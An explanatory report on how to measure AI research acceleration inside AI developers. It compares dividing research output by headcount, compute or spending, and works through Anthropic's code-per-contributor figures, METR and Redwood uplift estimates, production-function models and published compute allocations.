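# Choosing a denominator for AI research acceleration: researchers, compute or dollars

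## What an acceleration figure measures and why the denominator matters

AI developers now use their own models for much of the work of AI research, especially writing code and running experiments. An acceleration figure measures how much faster that research goes than it did in an earlier period. People calculate nearly every such figure by dividing a measure of research output, such as lines of code or a score on capability tests, by a denominator, which can be the number of researchers, the computing power, the money or the time that went into it. They then compare this ratio with the same ratio at an earlier date. The result depends heavily on which denominator they choose.

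In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published three numbers that look hard to reconcile. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. In August the company's Risk Report said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A month later Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

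All three figures can be true at once because they measure different things. The 8x is code per contributor. The under-2x figure covers the whole research effort, where code is one input. The 26% is the share of all work that is AI-led, not a speed, so a company could report the same share whether its research had sped up tenfold or hardly at all.

### Researcher uplift, research speedup and pace of progress

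Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises what one researcher gets done, with other inputs unchanged. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, calls it "serial labor acceleration". Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the uplift using a hypothetical deal in which a company gives up AI and all its employees work X times faster at everything, including meetings. The uplift is the X at which the company would not care whether it took the deal or kept things as they are. A 2026 note by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, gives an example. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps only with coding, then producing 8 times as much code works out to an uplift of about 2.83x.

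Research speedup is the factor by which research as a whole goes faster, counting labor and compute together. It is usually smaller than the uplift, because faster researchers still have to wait for machines to run their experiments. In the same note, Kwa converts the 2.83x uplift into a research speedup of 1.77x. Anthropic's 8x and a research speedup below 2x can therefore both be correct. The conversion from one to the other rests on Kwa's own assumptions, and some colleagues at METR disagree with them.

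Pace of progress is the improvement in model capability per unit of calendar time, whether it comes from new staff, bigger clusters, lucky ideas or AI assistance. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found Anthropic's models improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. The part of an acceleration that comes from AI doing research work is the AI-attributable acceleration, which has to be estimated separately. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guessed that this part was perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, and non-AI factors probably played a part in late 2025.

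When AI assistance is the only thing that changes, it speeds up individual engineers more than overall AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6x speedup in engineering becomes only about a 1.15x or 1.2x speedup in overall progress. Engineering is only part of the labor, and labor is only one input to better algorithms, since experiments also need compute. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and larger training runs and more data supply the rest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments, but says the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with those metrics because research has many potential bottlenecks.

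### The two jobs of a denominator

One use of a denominator is to compare developers of different sizes at a single moment. Suppose developer A has 1,000 researchers and gets 500 useful results a year, while developer B has 200 researchers and gets 150. A gets more results in total, but B gets more per researcher, with 0.75 against 0.5. B's lead may come from giving each researcher more compute. If A has 1,000 units of research compute and B has 400, A gets more results per unit, with 0.5 against about 0.38. The ranking depends on which denominator is chosen, and better data would not change that.

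The other job is to remove growth in inputs when a developer is compared with its own past. A company that doubles its results by doubling its staff has grown, but its researchers are no faster than before. For this job the size of the company drops out. Let A go from 500 results to 1,000 with the same 1,000 researchers: results per researcher rise from 0.5 to 1.0, which is 2x. Let B go from 150 to 300 with the same 200 researchers: they rise from 0.75 to 1.5, which is also 2x. A's headcount is five times B's, but each headcount appears both before and after, so it cancels. In general:

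acceleration figure = growth in output ÷ growth in the denominator

A denominator that stays constant has a growth factor of one, so it doesn't affect the acceleration figure, however large it is. If B had doubled its staff to 400 during the period, its figure would have been 1x.

An acceleration figure depends on how fast its denominator has been growing, and the candidate denominators grow at very different rates. The table shows an imaginary developer whose research output doubles in a year. Its compute triples, which is the current rate Kwa gives, and the other growth rates are only for illustration.

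| Denominator | Growth over the year | Acceleration figure |
|---|---|---|
| None (time only) | none | 2.0x |
| Researchers | 1.25x | 1.6x |
| Spending | 2x | 1.0x |
| Research compute | 3x | 0.67x |

The same developer in the same year has doubled its speed, stood still or slowed by a third.

Pace of progress needs slightly different treatment because it compares two rates of improvement. Suppose that capability scores rise by a fixed number of points each time training compute triples. If compute triples every year, scores rise by the same amount every year, and progress doesn't accelerate. Compute causes acceleration only if it starts growing faster. Anthropic announced its model Mythos in April 2026, and Benjamin Todd worries in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model's jump in ability might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that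 the company can't sustain. METR looked into the same possibility for Anthropic's models as a group. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration it found.

### A simple production function

Dividing by one input ignores whatever the other inputs contributed. Economists handle several inputs at once with a production function, a formula that gives output from the amounts of labor and compute used. The simplest common version, the Cobb-Douglas function, is:

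output = labor^a × compute^(1−a)

Labor here means the number of researchers multiplied by their uplift from AI. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly output responds to labor. Because the two exponents add up to one, doubling both inputs doubles output, while doubling only one raises it by less.

Redwood Research tentatively sets the exponent a at 0.55. With an uplift of 2.83x and compute unchanged, output rises by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77, which is the source of Kwa's research speedup. With the same exponent, uplift would have to reach about 3.5x for research as a whole to double in speed. But Redwood also considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, and for an uplift of 4x those values give research speedups of about 2.6x and 1.5x. People who agree on how much AI helps each researcher can therefore still disagree about whether research has doubled in speed.

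The formula also shows a weakness in dividing by any one input. If compute triples while the researchers stay the same and get no uplift from AI, then with a at 0.55, output rises by a factor of 3^0.45, or about 1.64x. Output per researcher also rises 1.64x, which looks like AI acceleration even though AI did none of the research. Output per unit of compute falls to 0.55x, which looks like a decline even though the researchers are as good as before. The correct answer is 1x, and only a denominator that weights labor and compute by their exponents would give it, but nobody knows those exponents well.

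### The baseline period

Every comparison with the past needs a baseline period, the stretch of time that counts as 1x. Moving it can change a figure as much as changing the denominator does. Anthropic describes the baseline for its 8x figure as 2021 to 2025 in the introduction of its post and as 2024 in the body. By Anthropic's account, code per engineer was flat through 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so an average that includes 2025 gives a higher baseline. On Kwa's reading of the company's data, code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. The 8x therefore becomes 3.2x when measured from the end of 2025 and about 1.4x when measured from early 2026.

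METR's estimate has the same sensitivity. Its measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and its baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that scores have since risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR says the true acceleration could be lower, partly because the baseline may have been unusually slow. AP (2026) inadvertently changed the baseline when it described Anthropic as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, because a year before the report was November 2025, which falls within METR's fast period.

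Other figures compare research done with AI to the same research done without it, rather than to research from an earlier period. Anthropic's "not yet twice as fast" does this, as does Redwood's test for researcher uplift. This comparison holds staff and compute fixed, so it needs no denominator to remove their growth. But nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have worked in August 2026 without AI. Someone has to estimate that speed from staff surveys or from a model like the one above, whereas a company can count its engineers and its code.

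### Who uses which denominator

Headcount is the most familiar denominator. Anthropic uses it when reporting code per engineer, and Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift starts from that ratio.

Research compute is used more often as a check than as a published denominator. METR used growth in training compute this way, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track.

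Spending allows people and machines to be measured in the same unit. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the capital share of research spending, which is the percentage that goes to compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) compares the company's internal use of AI agents with its human labor costs.

Total output is the denominator of Anthropic's 26%, which divides the work that Claude leads by all the research work done.

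METR divides progress by time alone in its headline estimate. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, does the same and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new type of model can speed up progress even if no AI did any of the research, so a measure that divides only by time can't distinguish this kind of acceleration from acceleration caused by AI doing research.

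These choices matter to governments because rules may depend on them. Chan and colleagues expect that policymakers will have to decide what companies must report and how to set regulatory thresholds to match the real pace of automation. Anthropic already has its own threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of Anthropic's report. An estimate that close to 2 could fall on either side of the threshold with a different denominator or a baseline a few months later. Outsiders can't easily redo the calculation because Anthropic redacted most of the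 evidence that METR had found most informative.

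## Dividing by researchers

Headcount is the easiest denominator for outsiders to check. Chan and colleagues point out that human resources departments already record a company's number of employees, their roles and their salaries, and that anyone can gather some of this from sources such as LinkedIn. A company could compile its compute use about as easily but would be more reluctant to publish it, because compute figures reveal its resources and research productivity to competitors.

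A better reason than convenience to divide by researchers is that people are the input AI replaces first. AI agents write code, run experiments and analyze results, which researchers used to do themselves. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the agents that employees direct were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research organization the ratio was 19 to 1, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). The junior share of Anthropic's new technical hires also fell, from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026.

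Output per person also rises before overall progress does, so anyone tracking uplift would see the change coming earlier. Kwa estimates that doubling the speed of research would take a researcher uplift of about 3.5x, and that AI would be doing more than 90% of the coding by then. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research ranks uplift among the most relevant things to track for judging how close a company is to fully automating AI research.

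Finally, data on individuals make it possible to follow the same person over time, which removes the effect of changes in who works at the company. Wilmers and colleagues did this and found that employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. They compared 192 engineers who had taken up agents with 74 who had not, and the adopters' code output grew substantially after they switched. Engineers deleted or reverted agent-written code no more often than human-written code, which is some evidence that the extra code wasn't junk. But engineers chose when to adopt agents, a limitation the study acknowledges. Someone about to start a code-heavy project has more reason to try an agent, so their output might have risen anyway.

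### Anthropic's code per contributor

The 8x that Anthropic reported for the second quarter of 2026 measures lines of code merged (accepted into the company's shared codebase) per contributor per day. In an amended securities filing, Anthropic disclosed that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as the average for 2024, according to a news brief, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

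The 8x and 45x figures are both multiples of the 2024 level, so their baselines are close enough to compare, but it is much less clear that their units match. The 8x covers merged lines, while the 45x covers code "contributed", which may be a broader category. Anthropic has used both narrow and broad counts before. It reported that in May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the lines merged, while the company's leaders put the share at 90% or more when they included scripts and experimental code. The denominators may also differ, because "engineer" could be a smaller group than "contributor".

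The growth rates are another reason to doubt that the 45x continues Kwa's quarterly series. In that series, code per person grew by a factor of 2.3 in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.4 in the second. The 45x would mean it grew by a factor of 5.6 in the third. Such a jump is possible because agents work for longer on their own with each new model, but a change of unit could also produce it. Without published definitions, it is safer to treat the two figures as separate series.

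Two counts of code can grow at different rates even over roughly the same months. Commits (saved batches of changes) per engineer rose to 5.1 times their December 2025 level in about six months, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. Lines merged per contributor rose only 3.2x between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

None of these numbers measures productivity, although TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) calls the 45x a productivity gain in its headline. Anthropic describes even the 8x as "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. Estimating productivity from code output requires a model of how researchers spend their time.

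### From code to researcher uplift

The uplift of 2.83x that Kwa derived from the 8x in July 2026 comes from a model that treats research as a mix of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. It is another Cobb-Douglas function, this time for one researcher's working day:

research per person = code^b × other work^(1−b)

The exponent b is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. Kwa also assumes that AI doesn't help with the other work, so only the amount of code changes. Research per person then grows by a factor of 8^0.5 × 1^0.5, or about 2.83.

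The estimate depends on both assumptions. Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding because that was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable, and says that a more thorough analysis should vary this share. The same 8x would give an uplift of 2x if the share were a third, and about 4.3x if it were 70%. The assumption that AI helps only with coding is deliberately pessimistic. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times faster, the uplift would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x.

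Using Cobb-Douglas also means assuming a particular degree of substitution between code and other work. The two might be complements, so that extra code is worth little without extra thinking, or substitutes, so that a researcher can make up for less thinking by running more code. Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with a more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, in which a number called σ sets how easily one kind of work replaces the other. Low values mean complements, high values mean substitutes, and a value of 1 gives Cobb-Douglas. The table shows some of Kwa's results for 8x code.

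| σ | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift is nearly the same whether code and other work are complements or substitutes, because the 8x measures code produced, which depends on both how fast people code and how long they spend coding. If the two are complements, faster coding leads researchers to spend less time on it and more on whatever is holding them up. To still produce 8 times the code in 17% of their time, they must be coding about 23 times faster, which frees many hours for everything else. If the two are substitutes, researchers shift most of their day into coding, so a speedup of only 4.8x produces the same amount of code. That speedup is smaller, but they benefit from it for most of the day, so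 the two effects nearly cancel.

They cancel this well only by coincidence. In Kwa's algebra, the effect of σ almost disappears when code has grown by a factor of e², about 7.4, and 8 is close to that. For 45, which is much larger, the same formulas give an uplift of 3.7x when σ is 0.5, 6.7x when σ is 1 and 12.2x when σ is 2. So even if the 45x counts the same thing as the 8x, it gives a much less precise estimate of researcher uplift.

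Kwa also infers from the 8x that other work is not a hard limit on research. If each piece of research needed a fixed amount of other work, researchers could free up at most half their day by coding faster. They could then double their other work and would need only twice the code, but code has grown by much more than that. The inference assumes that researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done. Someone who already believes that other work is a hard limit could instead conclude that Anthropic's staff are writing a lot of code that their research doesn't need.

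### Wordier and less useful code

The calculation so far also treats a line of code written in 2026 as equal to a line written before 2025, but AI models may use more lines to do the same job. Kwa cites a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025, in which open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without. The ten developers who completed both kinds of task added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa calls the central estimate "sketchy".

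Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves a 4.4x increase in code. Kwa also makes a second correction, because AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than the code that matters most. That correction alone lowers the uplift from 2.83x to between 2.33x and 2.66x. With both corrections, the uplift falls to between 1.84x and 2.08x.

Kwa doubts that wordiness distorts the 8x increase in code per person by more than a factor of about two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code by the end of 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. Newer Claude models don't seem much wordier than the ones from that time, so most of the later growth from 2.5x to 8x should be real. The argument is reasonable but relies on an anecdotal impression of the models. Anthropic could test it directly by stripping unneeded lines from samples of old and new code.

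Code that works but adds little to research is harder to correct for. Kwa describes colleagues at METR who now have AI redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check, or diagram how a project's tasks depend on each other. Nobody would have written that code by hand, but all of it counts toward lines per person.

Nate Rush, one of the METR colleagues who disagree with Kwa, accepts that an uplift of 2x is plausible but thinks Kwa has updated too far on a single metric. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and around half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5x. Kwa's formula would turn that into an uplift of about 1.6x, compared with Kwa's central estimate of 2.5x. They are using the same data and disagree mainly about how much of the new code is worth having, which nobody outside Anthropic can check.

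### Asking the researchers

A company can also ask its staff how much AI helps them. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower but finds the general picture plausible.

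The poll is hard to reconcile with the code data from the same months. Code per person in the first quarter was 5.8 times the old level, which gives an uplift of 2.4x in Kwa's simple formula. For the uplift to reach 4x, AI would also have had to make all other work nearly three times faster. Kwa notes that Anthropic said in April that the acceleration was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment.

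People also misjudge their own speed. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with the tools explains part of that error, and Anthropic's researchers are very experienced with them. But METR reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and concluded that the results provided little evidence about overall risk. It objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and recommended changes to all three.

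In April 2026 Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the uplift at Anthropic was far lower, at about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. Greenblatt also believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5x than to 4x. This is an outsider's judgment made without internal data, so it can't refute the survey. The disagreement matters for forecasts, because a real uplift of 4x would have cut Greenblatt's median estimate of the time until AI could fully automate coding from four years to about 1.3.

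Some of the gap may come from people answering different questions. Greenblatt distinguishes researcher uplift from how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, and the second number can be much higher. For example, in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Measured by how long the work would have taken without AI, the speedup was enormous. But Anthropic had never assigned anyone to spend four years on those errors. Without Claude it would have lost the benefit of the fixes, which it evidently valued at less than four years of an engineer's time. To avoid this problem, the survey asked only about projects that people would have done anyway, although it is unclear how carefully respondents followed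 that instruction.

### Who counts as a researcher

Anthropic's graph of code output divides by "active contributors" rather than strictly by researchers. Kwa reports that this means every distinct author of code in the past twelve months. Suppose 100 engineers each merge 100 lines a day, and then 50 salespeople start using Claude to write code and merge 10 lines a day each. The total rises from 10,000 lines to 10,500, but there are now 150 contributors, so the average falls by 30%, from 100 lines to 70, even though none of the engineers has slowed down.

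Because the window is twelve months long, salespeople who lose interest stay in the denominator for up to a year after their last contribution. When they drop out, the ratio climbs back to 100. The same thing happens when an engineer quits. Kwa considers it unlikely that a shrinking pool of contributors accounts for much of the 8x, while Rush is more suspicious about which people the figure covers. At a company where AI lets more people code, the pool seems more likely to grow, which would make the 8x too low as a measure of what engineers produce.

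The average can also hide an uneven gain. Anthropic writes that the "typical engineer" merged 8 times as much code, but Kwa explains that the figure is total code divided by total contributors, which is a mean. If 10 people out of 100 produced 71 times as much as before and the output of the other 90 did not change, the mean would also be 8 times as high. Publishing the median alongside the mean would show how widely the gain is spread.

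Chan and colleagues offer a stricter definition for a count of AI researchers. They exclude business, operational, marketing and legal staff, as well as anyone who builds software products, features or services on top of existing AI systems. They want the remaining headcount broken down by team, with pre-training staff listed separately from trust and safety staff, for example. Using this count would also change the numerator, which would no longer include fixes to a commercial programming interface. Some staff would still be hard to classify, such as the engineers who improve Claude Code, which is both a product that Anthropic sells and a tool that its researchers use every day.

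Chan and colleagues' definition doesn't mention contractors. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers on staff and pays an outside firm for another 500 people who write training tasks. If it hires those 500 directly, output per researcher immediately drops by a third. If it instead ends the contract and gives the work to agents, its headcount stays at 1,000, so the measure misses a clear case of AI replacing people.

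Seniority is a smaller problem, at least so far. 华尔街见闻 reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical staff fell from 21% to 14% between early 2025 and 2026, and experienced people presumably get more done with or without AI. If a senior employee produces twice as much as a junior one, this shift raises average output by only about 4%. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting seniority along with headcount, and also a measure of individual performance such as salaries or the number of commits. Commits would be a poor choice because AI directly inflates their number.

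Dividing by headcount also assumes that twice as many people would get twice as much done. Greenblatt argues that having X times as many employees is much less useful than having the same employees work X times faster. This matters at a company that, according to 华尔街见闻, tripled in size within a year. If its research output rose sixfold over that year, output per person doubled. But if tripling the staff would only have doubled output without AI, AI was responsible for a factor of three. Output per person can therefore understate AI's contribution at a fast-growing company, even if none of the hiring was done to dilute the figure.

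### When people leave the work

AI also affects how many researchers a company wants, so the denominator is partly a result of what it is supposed to help measure. Chan and colleagues treat a falling headcount as a possible sign of automation in its own right, although headcount could also fall because of funding cycles, the job market or a change of strategy.

For now, headcount is rising. The number of technical jobs at Anthropic kept growing even though, in an April 2026 survey, about a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Chan and colleagues expect this pattern because, as long as research depends on things that only people can do, AI makes human labor more valuable and a company will want more of it.

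Human attention is the scarce resource at Anthropic. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that about 80% of the time in interactive agent sessions is spent waiting for a person to respond. "Meta-work", which includes building tools to monitor agents, grew from 10% to 22% of employees' work. Anthropic also says human code review is a new bottleneck.

In these conditions code per person can keep climbing long after research per person has leveled off. In Kwa's model, with σ at 0.5 and AI helping only with coding, an 8x increase in code means an uplift of 2.75x, a 100x increase means 3.85x, and a 1,000x increase means 3.98x. Code per person can grow without limit, but the uplift can never pass 4x because AI doesn't speed up the other half of the job.

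If AI takes over the rest of the job, research per person also loses its upper limit. Suppose a developer's AI systems do as much research as 10,000 unaided people. Research per person is then equivalent to the work of 100 unaided people if the developer has 100 researchers, 1,000 if it has 10, and 10,000 if it has one. With no researchers, the ratio is undefined. Research goes at the same speed in all four cases. Researcher uplift has the same weakness, since it measures how much faster the remaining employees would have to work to make up for losing AI, and no speed is high enough once nobody is left.

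Anthropic takes seriously a scenario in which people still set the direction of research and judge the results, but a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, which is 100 to 1,000 times the output per head. A developer that reached this point and then laid off half its staff could double its output per head without speeding up its research. In the scenario where AI systems design their own successors, Anthropic expects the pace of progress to depend entirely on compute and on how quickly those systems find ways to use it more efficiently.

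## Dividing by research compute

Dividing by compute is mainly meant to separate better research from bigger purchases, which dividing by headcount can't do. A developer can get a more capable model by training on more chips, without learning anything new. If it reaches last year's capability with a third of last year's compute, somebody has found a better way to train a model. Compute will also remain available as a denominator when AI does all the research and there are no researchers left to count.

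Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x per year and OpenAI's 3x, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. With that much extra compute, either company could release better models every year even if its research stalled. AI may cause some of this growth, since a developer has a strong incentive to buy more compute for its researchers when AI makes them faster, as Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026).

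Compute is also easier to check than most inputs. Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as Wheatley reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

### Compute efficiency and progress per unit of research compute

"Dividing by compute" can mean two different calculations. One is compute efficiency, which measures how little compute it takes to train a model to a fixed capability, such as a particular benchmark score. If reaching that score took 9 × 10^24 arithmetic operations last year and takes 3 × 10^24 this year, compute efficiency has tripled.

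The other calculation divides a developer's progress by all the compute the developer used for research. If the developer makes the same progress in two successive years but uses 100 units of research compute in the first and 200 in the second, its progress per unit of research compute halves.

The two can move in opposite directions. In the imaginary example below, progress is the number of times the developer halves the training compute needed to reach a fixed score.

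| Year | Research compute used | Training compute needed for the score | Gain in compute efficiency | Halvings per 100 units of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | falls from 8 to 4 | 2x | 1.0 |
| 2 | 400 | falls from 4 to 1 | 4x | 0.5 |

The developer's methods improved faster in year 2 than in year 1, but each unit of research compute produced half as much improvement. If the developer went back to 100 units in year 3 and achieved only one halving, the gain in compute efficiency would drop to 2x, while progress per unit would return to 1.0.

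Something like year 2 may be happening in practice. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) cataloged 36 innovations in pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. All of them were used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Barnett estimated how much compute each innovation took to develop and found that, among those that needed significant resources, the amount doubled every year. If a typical innovation is worth as much as it used to be, progress per unit of research compute is halving each year while compute efficiency keeps rising. But the catalog covers only two families of models, and recent innovations that took more compute to develop may be worth more than earlier ones.

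As with pace of progress, a developer accelerates only if its yearly gain in compute efficiency gets bigger.

### What counts as research compute

Research compute includes more than the final training run, which produces the model that a developer releases. Before that run, the developer tests ideas at various scales, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024 and, over slightly later periods, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers.

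A denominator that includes only final training runs can fall while total research compute rises. According to Epoch AI, the final run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. Over roughly the same time, OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Dividing by final-run compute makes GPT-5 look very efficient, but OpenAI may have achieved that efficiency by using more compute on experiments.

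Other kinds of compute are harder to classify. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies regularly publish breakdowns of their compute use. Besides research and serving customers, its categories include "internal inference", which means running models for the company's own purposes. This covers evaluations, coding agents and a model's practice attempts during reinforcement learning. The paper also has separate categories for idle chips and for customer conversations that the company later trains on.

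The table shows how much these choices can matter for an imaginary developer whose research output doubles in a year. Its final runs stay at 10 units of compute. Experiments go from 80 units to 140, evaluations from 5 to 10, and internal agents from 5 to 90.

| What counts as research compute | Year 1 | Year 2 | Acceleration figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs only | 10 | 10 | 2.0x |
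| Plus experiments | 90 | 150 | 1.2x |
| Plus evaluations | 95 | 160 | 1.19x |
| Plus internal agents | 100 | 250 | 0.8x |

Including evaluation compute barely changes the result because it is small and grows at about the same rate as everything else, but including agents' compute changes it a lot because that compute starts from almost nothing. Agents' compute belongs in the denominator if the question is whether research is improving faster than the developer is buying chips, since agents need chips too. But including it understates how much AI contributes to research, because agents use more compute as they do more work, and dividing by that compute removes some of their contribution.

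### Published compute allocations

The breakdown Anthropic published in September 2026 covers the week from July 13 to July 20. About 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Safety's share was about 12% when counting only research and development carried out by AI. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capability, and the compute used to run safety classifiers. The company also points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so its share of compute doesn't measure its share of effort.

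Leaving safety research out of the denominator to measure progress in capabilities would make little difference at these levels. If the safety share stayed at 6%, it would cancel out of any comparison between two periods. Even if it doubled to 12%, removing it would lower the denominator's growth factor by only about 6%. The published shares aren't enough to calculate an acceleration figure, because percentages for a single week don't show how fast the total is growing.

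Estimates in dollars are more complete. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. About $500 million of this went to final training runs, and the other $4.5 billion went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Epoch AI based this split on reports of OpenAI's total compute expenses and its own estimates of what the released models cost to train. For Anthropic in 2025, it estimated $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for serving customers, so research was about 60% of the two combined. It inferred both numbers from press reports of the company's finances.

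Anthropic has since disclosed in a securities filing that it spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, as Downing reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Most of this went to research, and less than a third to serving customers.

If research has been taking a growing share of compute, total compute is a poor proxy for research compute. For example, if a developer's total compute grows 4x in a year while the research share rises from 60% to 70%, its research compute grows by about 4.7x. Dividing by total compute would then overstate progress per unit of research compute by about 17%. It isn't certain that Anthropic's research share has grown, because the figures for 2025 and 2026 come from different sources and may use different definitions.

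### Estimates of yearly efficiency gains

The standard historical estimate of compute efficiency comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They analyzed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.83x a year. They put the total gain at about 22,000x.

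Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for that total piece by piece. They trained small models with one component changed at a time, such as the optimizer or how the model tracks word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a combined gain of 21.7x over the older baseline design, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9x more efficient. The improvements partly overlap, so each saves less compute when combined with the others.

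Even with generous allowances for better data and other factors they hadn't tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100x gain at small scale. They got much closer to 22,000x by assuming that some gains increase with the size of the training run. Their total for 2012 to 2023 is then 3,360x, or about 2.1x a year. Over three years, growth of 2.1x a year compounds to 9x, compared with 23x for growth of 2.83x a year.

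Estimates based on recent benchmark scores are far higher. Rough calculations for models released between 2023 and 2025 suggest that the training compute needed to reach a given score fell by about 16x to 60x a year. These calculations measure how quickly anyone can match an existing capability, which is usually easier than reaching it first. A follower can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude in this way. MiniMax's training compute doesn't include the compute that went into Claude, so its training looks more efficient than it was.

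Developers can also shift compute from training to answering questions without reducing the total. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth as much as a 10x increase in pre-training compute. But reasoning models use much more compute to answer each question, which a measure of training compute alone leaves out.

### Gains that grow with scale

The most important scale-dependent gain Gundlach and colleagues found came from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Before it, the leading design was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one word at a time. The team trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs, and compared how quickly prediction error fell as compute increased.

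Error fell faster with added compute for transformers than for LSTMs, so the gap between the designs widened with scale. To match the error of a transformer trained with about 10^15 operations, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. At a lower error level, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, around 10^22 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that an LSTM would need 352 times as much compute as an early form of the transformer.

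A change in how developers split a training budget between a bigger model and more data also became more valuable with scale, and was worth another 3.7x by 2023. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only about a fifth of the gains over nine years, but noted that this might be too low if the transformer also helped developers use more compute productively.

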